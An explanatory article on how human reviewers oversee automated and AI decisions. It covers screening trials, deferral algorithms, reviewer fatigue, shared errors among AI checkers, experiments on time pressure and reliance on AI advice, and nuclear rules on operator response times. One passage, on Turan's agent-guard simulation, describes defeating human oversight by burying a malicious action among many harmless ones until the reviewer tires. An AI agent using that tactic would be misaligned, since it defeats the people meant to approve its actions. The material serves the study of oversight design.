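In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, a radiologist still read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, which reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The final analysis looked at cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggest that the earlier reading missed something. HealthDay's *ai supported mammography screening noninferior to double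 reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that, among about 106,000 women, these occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without. The workload fell because many mammograms no longer got a second reading, and there was no sign that patients were worse off.

In Germany, radiologists read every mammogram but spent a median of 16 seconds on those the software had tagged as normal, against 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calculates that if nobody had read the 56.7% tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. This is encouraging for full automation of the easy cases, but the study did not run the programme that way.

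*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator determines the workload saving by choosing the threshold. An organisation can therefore always find a threshold that fits the staff it has. The danger is that it will lower the threshold because reviewers are scarce rather than because the software has become more reliable.

A threshold also works only if confidence tracks accuracy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. On mathematics problems, greater agreement generally meant greater accuracy. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A hospital that let the better model decide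 whenever its answers were unanimous would accept a wrong answer in about one in five of those cases.

Random sampling can expose this kind of failure. If people check a random 500 of the 10,000 daily payments, they see only about 5% of the mistakes. But if they find ten mistakes, the software's error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. This estimate covers decisions the software was confident about as well as those it was unsure of. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that sampling is inevitable, because machine output can grow with investment while the supply of experts depends on human time and learning.

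### When the queue moves the threshold

"Learning to defer" methods use past results to estimate which cases the software handles well and which a person should decide. Many of them assign a fixed penalty to using a person's time. Saketos and colleagues raise the penalty as the queue grows. Their rule adds the extra waiting that a referral causes to the penalty for the review itself, and refers the case only if the expected loss from a software mistake is greater than the total.

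In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. With these values, the rule refers the last case of a run to an idle expert if the machine's chance of being right is below 69%. This threshold falls to 44% when three cases are already waiting and to 9% when seven are. When eight are waiting, the queue is full and the machine decides regardless of its confidence.

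This uses the experts efficiently, but the workload then partly determines whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. A person could decide one customer's payment at nine in the morning, and a machine could decide another customer's identical payment at noon if the workload has risen by then.

The system needs an expert's review to learn whether the machine was right about a case. After a few lucky results, it might rate the machine as reliable, stop referring similar cases and never receive the reviews that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. On the medical questions, a method that treated the confidence score as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from reviews. The experts in the model never make mistakes, so these results don't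 show how the method would perform with tired or careless ones.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* applies a similar principle to several AI agents that send questions to the same person. Its method adds a penalty to each question for the attention it uses, so agents look for more information themselves when the person is busy. In small tests, the method's total loss is within a fraction of a percent of the lowest possible. Agents should also withdraw questions they have since answered themselves. This makes them ask more often but lowers the total loss, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well a system uses people's time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) sets a separate long-run workload limit for each worker and uses a method that learns which tasks each worker is good at during operation.

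### When each request tires the reviewer

The methods above assume that a reviewer gives the hundredth case of the day the same quality of attention as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. In the paper's model, a reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then becomes less accurate as cases accumulate.

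In one of their image-sorting tasks, the simulated reviewer starts out 70–90% accurate and can eventually fall to 40–50%. The software alone is right 65% of the time, so referring a case to an exhausted reviewer makes a mistake more likely. Their method counts the cases the reviewer has handled and gives more of the work to the software as she tires. It was more accurate than methods that assume human performance stays constant, no matter how the work was split between reviewer and software. It also handled patterns of fatigue that were not in its training data. But all the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same general type of curve.

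Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to AI agents that run commands and change files. A guard program scores the risk of each action, allows those with low scores and escalates the others, meaning that it asks a person to approve them. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action during her first C requests. After that, each request reduces her reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

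> reliability at request ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer still catches every dangerous action at the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Escalating too few requests lets the guard's own mistakes through, but escalating too many tires her. Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

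| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results are simulated, and Turan states that they follow directly from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody measured how quickly real reviewers tire. The curve assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is generous, and that a tired one never recovers, which is harsh.

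Turan did measure the guard's scores, on 125 deliberately difficult actions that he had labelled himself. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate almost every safe one too. Turan also measured agreement about which actions were risky, but his three reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters. They agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic one labelling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This suggests that reasonable people could also disagree, but does not show how much they would.

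In the model, an extra request worsens only the review of requests that come after it. A tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, so escalating more actions would do no harm if the guard could send the dangerous ones first. It usually can't, because actions arrive over time and the guard can't identify which are dangerous.

An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a C of 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, and after about 250 it succeeded as often as against the stricter guard.

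### Human checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends the problem from one team to a whole economy. In its model, a firm can safely automate a task only if the machine costs less than a worker and checking the result costs less than the firm's budget for checking. Computing power drives down the cost of automation. The cost of checking depends on people:

> cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is known / checker's experience

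Checkers gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulated cases. If AI takes over half the routine work and no practice replaces it, then in the model checkers' experience eventually halves and checking takes twice as much effort. The automation that created the need for reviewers would then also worsen the shortage of them.

The paper's model also predicts that firms will pay for expert checking mainly where failures are expensive for the firms themselves, as in health care and finance. The model's assumption about experts' wages matters a great deal. If wages rise faster than experience, as the paper assumes in an extension, more experienced checkers make each check more expensive rather than cheaper.

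### Letting machines do the checking

Automated checks could relieve the shortage. Suppose a second program checks the bank's 10,000 payments, clears 8,000 and refers 2,000 to people. The bank then needs 28 reviewers instead of 139. If the program misses 10% of the original 200 mistakes, and people still catch three quarters of those they see, 65 mistakes get through instead of 50, which may be acceptable given how many fewer reviewers the bank needs. If the program has the same weaknesses as the original software and misses half the mistakes, 125 get through.

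Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

> both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors overlap completely. With a correlation of 0.25, about the level the researchers measured in models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

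In a test of 15 models, choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. When claims were judged from the models' internal activity, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but using a checker from a different family lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, the share rose slightly.

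Adding more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for automated checking. It had leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge whether pieces of work met set criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The contrast may come partly from what counts as an error. In coding, one model was too strict and treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.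 Strict and lenient checkers rarely make the same mistake, but only the lenient checker's mistakes let bad work through.

Giving the checker different information may matter more than choosing a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a written specification can only compare code with itself, not with what the code is supposed to do. At the bank, a checker that can see whether the customer confirmed the payment by telephone is more likely to catch a mistake than one that rereads the same payment history.

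An organisation also needs to know how many mistakes its models share. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of them without human help by presenting two models with a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The test misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. People have to find those by examining a sample of the cases on which the models agree, which uses some of the team's review capacity.

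## Experiments: how time pressure changes a reviewer's decision

The calculations so far assumed that a reviewer has a fixed chance of catching the machine's mistakes, or that her chance falls as she tires. Time pressure may lower it too. A fraud analyst with ten seconds per payment still has the formal right to refuse it, but she may simply accept the software's verdict. Her approvals alone cannot show whether she is doing this. In an experiment, however, researchers know the right answer and can record what a person thought before seeing the machine's advice.

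### Measuring how far people follow advice

In the usual design, a participant makes a first judgment alone, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final judgment. When the judgment is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the software's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's.

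In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. Moving a long way towards advice is therefore not a fault in itself, and may just mean that the adviser is good. To see whether people still oversee the machine, researchers have to count how often people give up a correct answer when the machine is wrong.

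### Two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw some pairs for 2 seconds, some for 5 and some for 10. After the faces disappeared, participants had unlimited time to answer. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time (72 of the 78 pairs).

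| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| All pairs | 65.3% | 78.9% | 16.5% |

(The first three figures for accuracy before advice, and the overall share of changed answers, follow from the published averages.)

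The advice raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points after a 2-second look at the faces and by about 12 after a 10-second look, a statistically significant difference. Participants also changed their answers more often after the shorter look, but this does not prove that they trusted the system more. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried first answers were wrong more often, so an accurate system's advice differed from them more often. Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 produced about 15% more wrong first answers and 20% more changed ones, so most of the extra changes may reflect more frequent disagreement between the advice and the first answers.

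The system made two errors at each viewing time. On those pairs, seeing the advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, and two errors per viewing time are too few to settle whether time pressure weakens oversight. Over the whole experiment, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one on 138 of the 774 occasions when the system erred.

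Hua and colleagues had run the experiment once before with a different set of faces. The effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They suspected that participants had done too well unaided for help to make much difference, so they switched to a harder test. This explanation is reasonable, and they reported the first attempt openly. But it suggests that the effect depends on how hard the task is, and the effect was small even on the harder test.

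### Worse than the machine alone

Participants in the face-matching experiment would have done better by copying the system every time. The system made 6 errors in 78 pairs, while the average participant made about 16 with its help.

Participants had the final say, and according to the published counts, the extra errors came mostly from participants keeping a wrong first answer after the system had correctly contradicted it. They switched in only about half of these cases. Nearly all switches were towards the system's answer, so people rarely abandoned a correct answer that the system had confirmed.

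The same pattern appears in other tasks. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search simulated medical images for target letters, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not reduce the performance of people with the aid. But people with the aid did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had.

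A person who checks a much more accurate machine can easily make the final decisions less accurate, because the machine makes few errors for her to catch and gives many correct answers that she might overrule. Hua and colleagues mention one way to avoid this, which is to collect judgments from people and algorithms independently and combine them statistically. When researchers did this, the result was better than either alone. The person's judgment is then used as evidence instead of as a ruling on the machine's answer, although somebody must still decide how to combine the two.

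### Pathologists against a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real system that made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, the experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown.

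Average reliance on the software rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. The score is a variant of the weight of advice:

> reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This version always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. If the pathologist who first said 20% went down to 10% after the software said 40%, the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5 because she moved away, but her reliance score would still be 0.25. An expert's estimate of the same image can also drift over two weeks without any advice. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, it can raise the score even when people don't rely more on the advice.

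A separate analysis that did take direction into account gave a similar result. The software's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in the final judgment without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This makes it more likely that reliance on the software really increased, although the analysis did not formally test the difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.55 across 560 assessments, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

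Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful deference using the 25% share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the software was wrong, because the 7% is a share of all assisted assessments.

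In those 38 cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. But each average is based on only 19 cases, which varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

Good advice moved experts from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side in 29 cases, while bad advice did the reverse in 38. The software still reduced the average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that its hurried experts benefited most, and would miss the cases in which the software led them to the wrong side of a threshold that affects treatment.

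### When hurry made no difference

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an airport security experiment in which novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. For half the images, an aid indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat. Accuracy was 83.7% in the 5-second group and 90.4% in the 10-second group, but the researchers found no sign that hurried people depended more on the aid.

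They suggest several reasons. The aid was right only 85% of the time, while people working without it were right 88.3% of the time, so depending on it would have been a mistake. People with the aid did slightly worse than people without it. The time limit was also less strict than in earlier experiments that had found more dependence under pressure. In one of those, participants who were hurried while looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on the aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

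The default answer recorded when a reviewer doesn't respond affected the luggage experiment too. If a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded the answer as "no threat", and one person in the hurried group let the clock run out on the safe bags instead of answering. At a real checkpoint, the same rule would let a dangerous bag through whenever the screener was too slow. The shorter time limit lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a threat and by 4 points on safe bags.

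In another pair of luggage experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray, and the aid's advice appeared either before or after they inspected the image. Time pressure harmed performance both with and without the aid when the advice came before inspection, but only without the aid when it came after. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, although one might expect it to if it led people to follow a highly reliable aid more closely.

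Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers count as reliance. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments with simulated medical images, people searched less of the image when they were short of time and when they had an automated aid. This suggests they checked less, but it does not show that time pressure made them trust the aid more, because people without an aid also search less under a short deadline.

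### Advice before or after a first judgment

The timing of the AI's advice helps explain why time pressure increases reliance on it in some experiments and reduces it in others. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier studies. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

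Both results make sense if hurried people tend to keep the answer they started with, whether it was the machine's or their own, because questioning it takes time. Psychologists call this anchoring. If anchoring is the main mechanism, a deadline does not inherently favour the machine, and the designer of the procedure partly determines whose answer is kept by choosing which comes first.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested the order directly. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. A puzzle could have a best answer, worth one point, and an acceptable second-best answer, worth half a point. The AI gave the best answer 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70.

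In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds that they could exceed. The table gives each figure first without time pressure and then with it.

| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Share of wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
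| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | |
| Advice before any judgment | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first judgment | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came at the start, hurried people followed significantly more of the AI's poor advice. Asking them for their own judgment first kept that share lower, but it added about 14 seconds per puzzle and did not significantly improve their scores. The difference in how much poor advice people follow may not show up in average scores, because people who follow the AI more also accept more of its good advice. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay and the AI's mistakes would each cause.

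These participants also did better on average than the AI alone, unlike those who matched faces. The AI was much less accurate here, and people could check its answer against rules on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues found that the advantage came from people who seldom followed poor advice. Those who often followed it did not reliably beat the AI. Grouping people this way partly guarantees the result, because people score higher when they follow poor advice less often. But when the researchers grouped people by their behaviour in the first half of the session, those who had seldom followed poor advice still beat the AI in the second half.

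An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase in reliance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Once people had worked under pressure, they kept working fast after the clocks were gone. People might also keep up a pace that managers set during a busy week after the week is over, but a 20-minute session is too short to establish this.

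The results so far fit together better once the design of each experiment is taken into account:

| Experiment | What the time limit shortened | When advice came | The machine's accuracy | Reliance under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Looking at the faces, but not answering | After a first answer | 92.3%, far above participants | Slightly more changed answers |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The whole assessment | With the image, two weeks after a first estimate | Large errors on about half the images | Higher |
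| Rieger and colleagues | The whole inspection | Before the image | 85%, just below participants | No detectable change |
| Swaroop and colleagues | The whole puzzle | Before any judgment | Average score of 0.70 | Higher |

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and they changed it more often after a short look. This is consistent with anchoring, because the time limit weakened the first answer without limiting the time to think about the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao's team found that less time to observe did not consistently raise reliance, while less time to revise an answer usually lowered it. A bank that gave its analyst only a brief look at the file but plenty of time to consider the software's recommendation would therefore create a different problem from one that rushed her final decision.

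### Deciding before the advice arrives

In an emergency, a person may act before an automated system makes a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones. A countdown ran while a voice described each case for about a minute and a half, and it ended 30 seconds after the description did. The clinicians had to decide in that time whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. In half the cases, an AI system recommended an answer when the description ended, and its recommendations were right 75% of the time.

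In about a third of the decisions due to get a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. In many of the others, the clinician had also chosen an answer by then, and few changed it. Correct recommendations led clinicians to change a wrong answer to a right one 15 times, and wrong recommendations led them to change a right answer to a wrong one twice.

These clinicians made the final decision themselves, but often on incomplete information. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the physical examination findings. Even so, their decisions were correct more often when they had both the AI's summary of the case and its recommendations than when they had no AI support. All the clinicians worked against the clock, so the experiment cannot show how they would have used the advice with more time.

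Twelve participants said they ignored the AI's recommendations, while 18 said they considered them. One emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful because it forced a pause. A surgical resident expected to find it harder to go against the AI in real life, assuming its developers had trained it to the best standard. A procedure that relies on staff to overrule a machine may therefore work differently with junior staff than with senior staff, even with the same deadline.

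### Failing to override without extra hurry

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* from November 2026, varied the AI's reliability rather than the time people had. It shows that people can fail to overrule a machine for reasons other than time pressure.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could answer correctly only by overruling it. They did so more than half the time, but a reviewer who misses about 40% of a completely broken system's errors is a weak safeguard. Only 12.5% of the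 physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This approach had limited reliance on poor advice in the alien puzzles, but it did not improve oversight here. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

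Requiring a first judgment helps only if people can judge the case reasonably well on their own. The puzzles came with explicit rules, while heart sounds take skill to interpret, and in the final block the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw. This difference may explain why a first judgment helped with the puzzles but not with the heart sounds, though neither experiment tested this. The trial suggests that reviewers should see signs of the AI's uncertainty, and that hospitals and developers should look for malfunctions across many cases, because a physician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to spot a pattern.

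More time would therefore not be enough to restore oversight if the reviewer has no way to recognise an error.

### Handing over the work as well as the decision

Deadlines can also change how much of the work people do themselves. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications with AI tools of their choice, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers recorded each developer's steps and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The score is the estimated share of steps saved by using AI, so a developer who took 12 steps on a job that would have taken 20 scores 0.4.

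The average score was 0.31 when developers had four hours and 0.45 when they had one. Those with less time handed more subtasks to the AI and reused more of its output directly. Developers who handed over more generally understood the finished program less well, although some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks and understood their programs well. A developer who does not understand a program is less able to judge whether to approve it, so a tight deadline during development can weaken a later review even if the review itself has no deadline.

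The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than it seems. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance on AI, and used the short deadline to check that their new score would detect the increase. Two better-known measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and the mental effort they reported, did not differ significantly between the groups.

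### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments set a time limit for each case, which imitates deadline pressure, but many real reviewers face volume pressure instead. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because each case is timed. Patent examiners have a limited number of hours per application and can decide where to spend them. Reviewers with many cases can spend longer on difficult ones and less time on easy ones, which they couldn't do with a ten-second limit on each. That freedom does not necessarily help. Hua and colleagues cite research in which one time limit for a whole set of faces did more harm than a separate limit for each pair.

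Rare errors are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. The system in the face-matching experiment was wrong on one pair in 13, and participants knew its accuracy. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, a participant would have to judge 6,000 pairs to see six errors, the number Hua and colleagues included in 78 pairs. A 20-minute session can't show how closely someone checks a system's answers after weeks without finding a mistake.

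Training does not reliably remove the problem. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the job relied less on the software. Hua and colleagues, however, cite studies in which professionals with face-matching experience did no better than people without it, and missed many fraudulent passports. Specialist facial examiners do outperform novices, but a border agency cannot assume that ordinary passport officers will.

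Real consequences could make people check a machine's recommendation more carefully or defer to it more. Participants in the alien experiments received $7, and the best performer in each group got another $3. A physician treating a patient has far more reason to check. She also has more reason to fear blame, and several clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried about the legal consequences of ignoring an AI recommendation that turned out to be right. If an organisation records every disagreement with the machine but never records careless agreement, its staff may defer more than paid volunteers would, even with plenty of time.

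## Safety engineering: minimum times before operators are relied on

The designers of a nuclear power station have to decide years in advance what its operators will have to do in the first minutes after a pipe breaks. If cooling water must reach the fuel within five minutes, either a machine starts the pumps or an operator has to notice the fault, understand it and press the right buttons in that time. Nuclear regulators have written unusually explicit rules about how much time an operator must have before a design may depend on her decision.

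### Thirty minutes without help

Inspectors from the United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge plants against a set of safety principles. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically for every fast-acting fault, typically one that develops in less than 30 minutes, and then work without human help. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) is the inspectors' guide to applying ESS.8.

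During that half hour, operators may still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and they may step in if the system fails to work properly. However, they may not switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. This restriction makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown costs the company some electricity sales, while cancelling necessary cooling could damage the fuel. A fixed order of precedence also prevents the kind of conflict between human and automatic instructions that preceded the mid-air collision at Überlingen in 2002.

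The 30-minute rule assumes that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet knowing what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers build systems that can initially work without operators, for example by providing enough cooling water that nobody has to start anything early. Like a hold on a payment, the extra water gives people time to decide.

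### When the clock starts

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose reference levels guide national regulators, counts the 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident. ONR counts them from the moment control room staff learn that a safety system is needed. These moments are often close together, but a slow alarm can delay the second.

Suppose a leak starts at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 4. Operators need 18 minutes to understand the problem and plan a response, then 6 minutes to open the valves. Calculations show that cooling must begin by minute 38.

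| | Realistic estimate | European reference levels | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators may begin to act | Minute 22 | Minute 30 | Minute 34 |
| Valves open | Minute 28 | Minute 36 | Minute 40 |
| In time for minute 38? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the UK guidance, the designer would have to automate the valves, delay the need for cooling, or justify an exception, even though the operators would probably finish ten minutes early. If operators needed more than 30 minutes to work out what to do, the designer would have to use the longer time.

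The European half-hour rule gives less protection when the alarm is late. An alarm at minute 25 would leave operators only five minutes, although the reference levels separately require that control room staff have enough time to understand the situation. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

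Engineers work out the time available by modelling how the fault develops and how the plant responds. They estimate the time required by breaking the task into steps, running it on a simulator or watching people do it. ONR expects cautious estimates that include time for operators to finish what they were doing and orient themselves. It also recommends checking whether a small delay would make the outcome much worse, as in the earlier calculations where losses jump at a deadline.

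Operators may still be unreliable even when they have the minimum time. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on their performance and may not be the main one, because alarms, written procedures and training also affect it.

ONR strongly expects new plants to meet the 30-minute minimum, but it allows exceptions. The company that runs an older plant can argue that automating an action is not reasonably practicable. It must then show that operators will notice the alarm, that the action is simple and that staff practise it regularly. Studies that estimate the overall probability of accidents use realistic response times instead of the fixed 30 minutes.

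ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may need far less time because she is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response to all of them is to stop the crane.

### The American standard

In the American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, the minimum time depends on the kind of accident. The first edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gave designers a test for whether they could leave an action to operators or had to automate it or redesign the system. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the times in the 1994 edition, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that the action requires.

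| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 minutes |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 minutes |

These minimum times are for plant design, not for setting how quickly operators should work. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the 1994 edition excludes using them as the basis for times in procedures or training.

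Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean engineering company, consider it too cautious to assume a 30-minute delay in every case. For a break in one particular pipe, safety analyses of several Korean plants assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes, while the analysis of the American design on which the plants were based assumed 10. Assuming a shorter delay makes the calculated accident less severe and so increases the calculated safety margin, but the larger margin is real only if operators act that quickly.

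### Do the minimum times match what crews do?

In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) tested the diagnosis times in the standard, then still a draft, on a control room simulator. Twenty-four crews from three electricity companies faced up to ten simulated faults each. The researchers recorded when each crew took its first correct action, then estimated how long it would take for 95% of crews to do so.

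| Simulated fault | Time in the draft standard | Time for 95% of crews |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump stops | 5 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Condenser tube leaks | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
| Condenser loses its vacuum | 5 minutes | 6 minutes 27 seconds |
| Main steam relief valve fails | 10 minutes | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| Fuel element damage | 20 minutes | 22 seconds |

Crews usually acted within the draft's limits, but rarer and more serious faults did not take longer to diagnose. Fuel damage set off a clear alarm, and crews had rehearsed the response well. For the condenser leak, crews had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. For the relief valve, someone had to walk to a panel at the back of the room. The time for the loss of vacuum overstates how long diagnosis took, because the researchers counted from the start of the fault and nobody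 knows when crews first noticed it.

Beare and colleagues therefore questioned whether the minimum time should depend on how rare an event is. Operators train hardest for some accidents that none of them has ever seen, so rarity is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an event is to them. But the stress of a real accident was the other reason for allowing more time, and a simulator cannot reproduce it. The study also included only three of the less frequent events.

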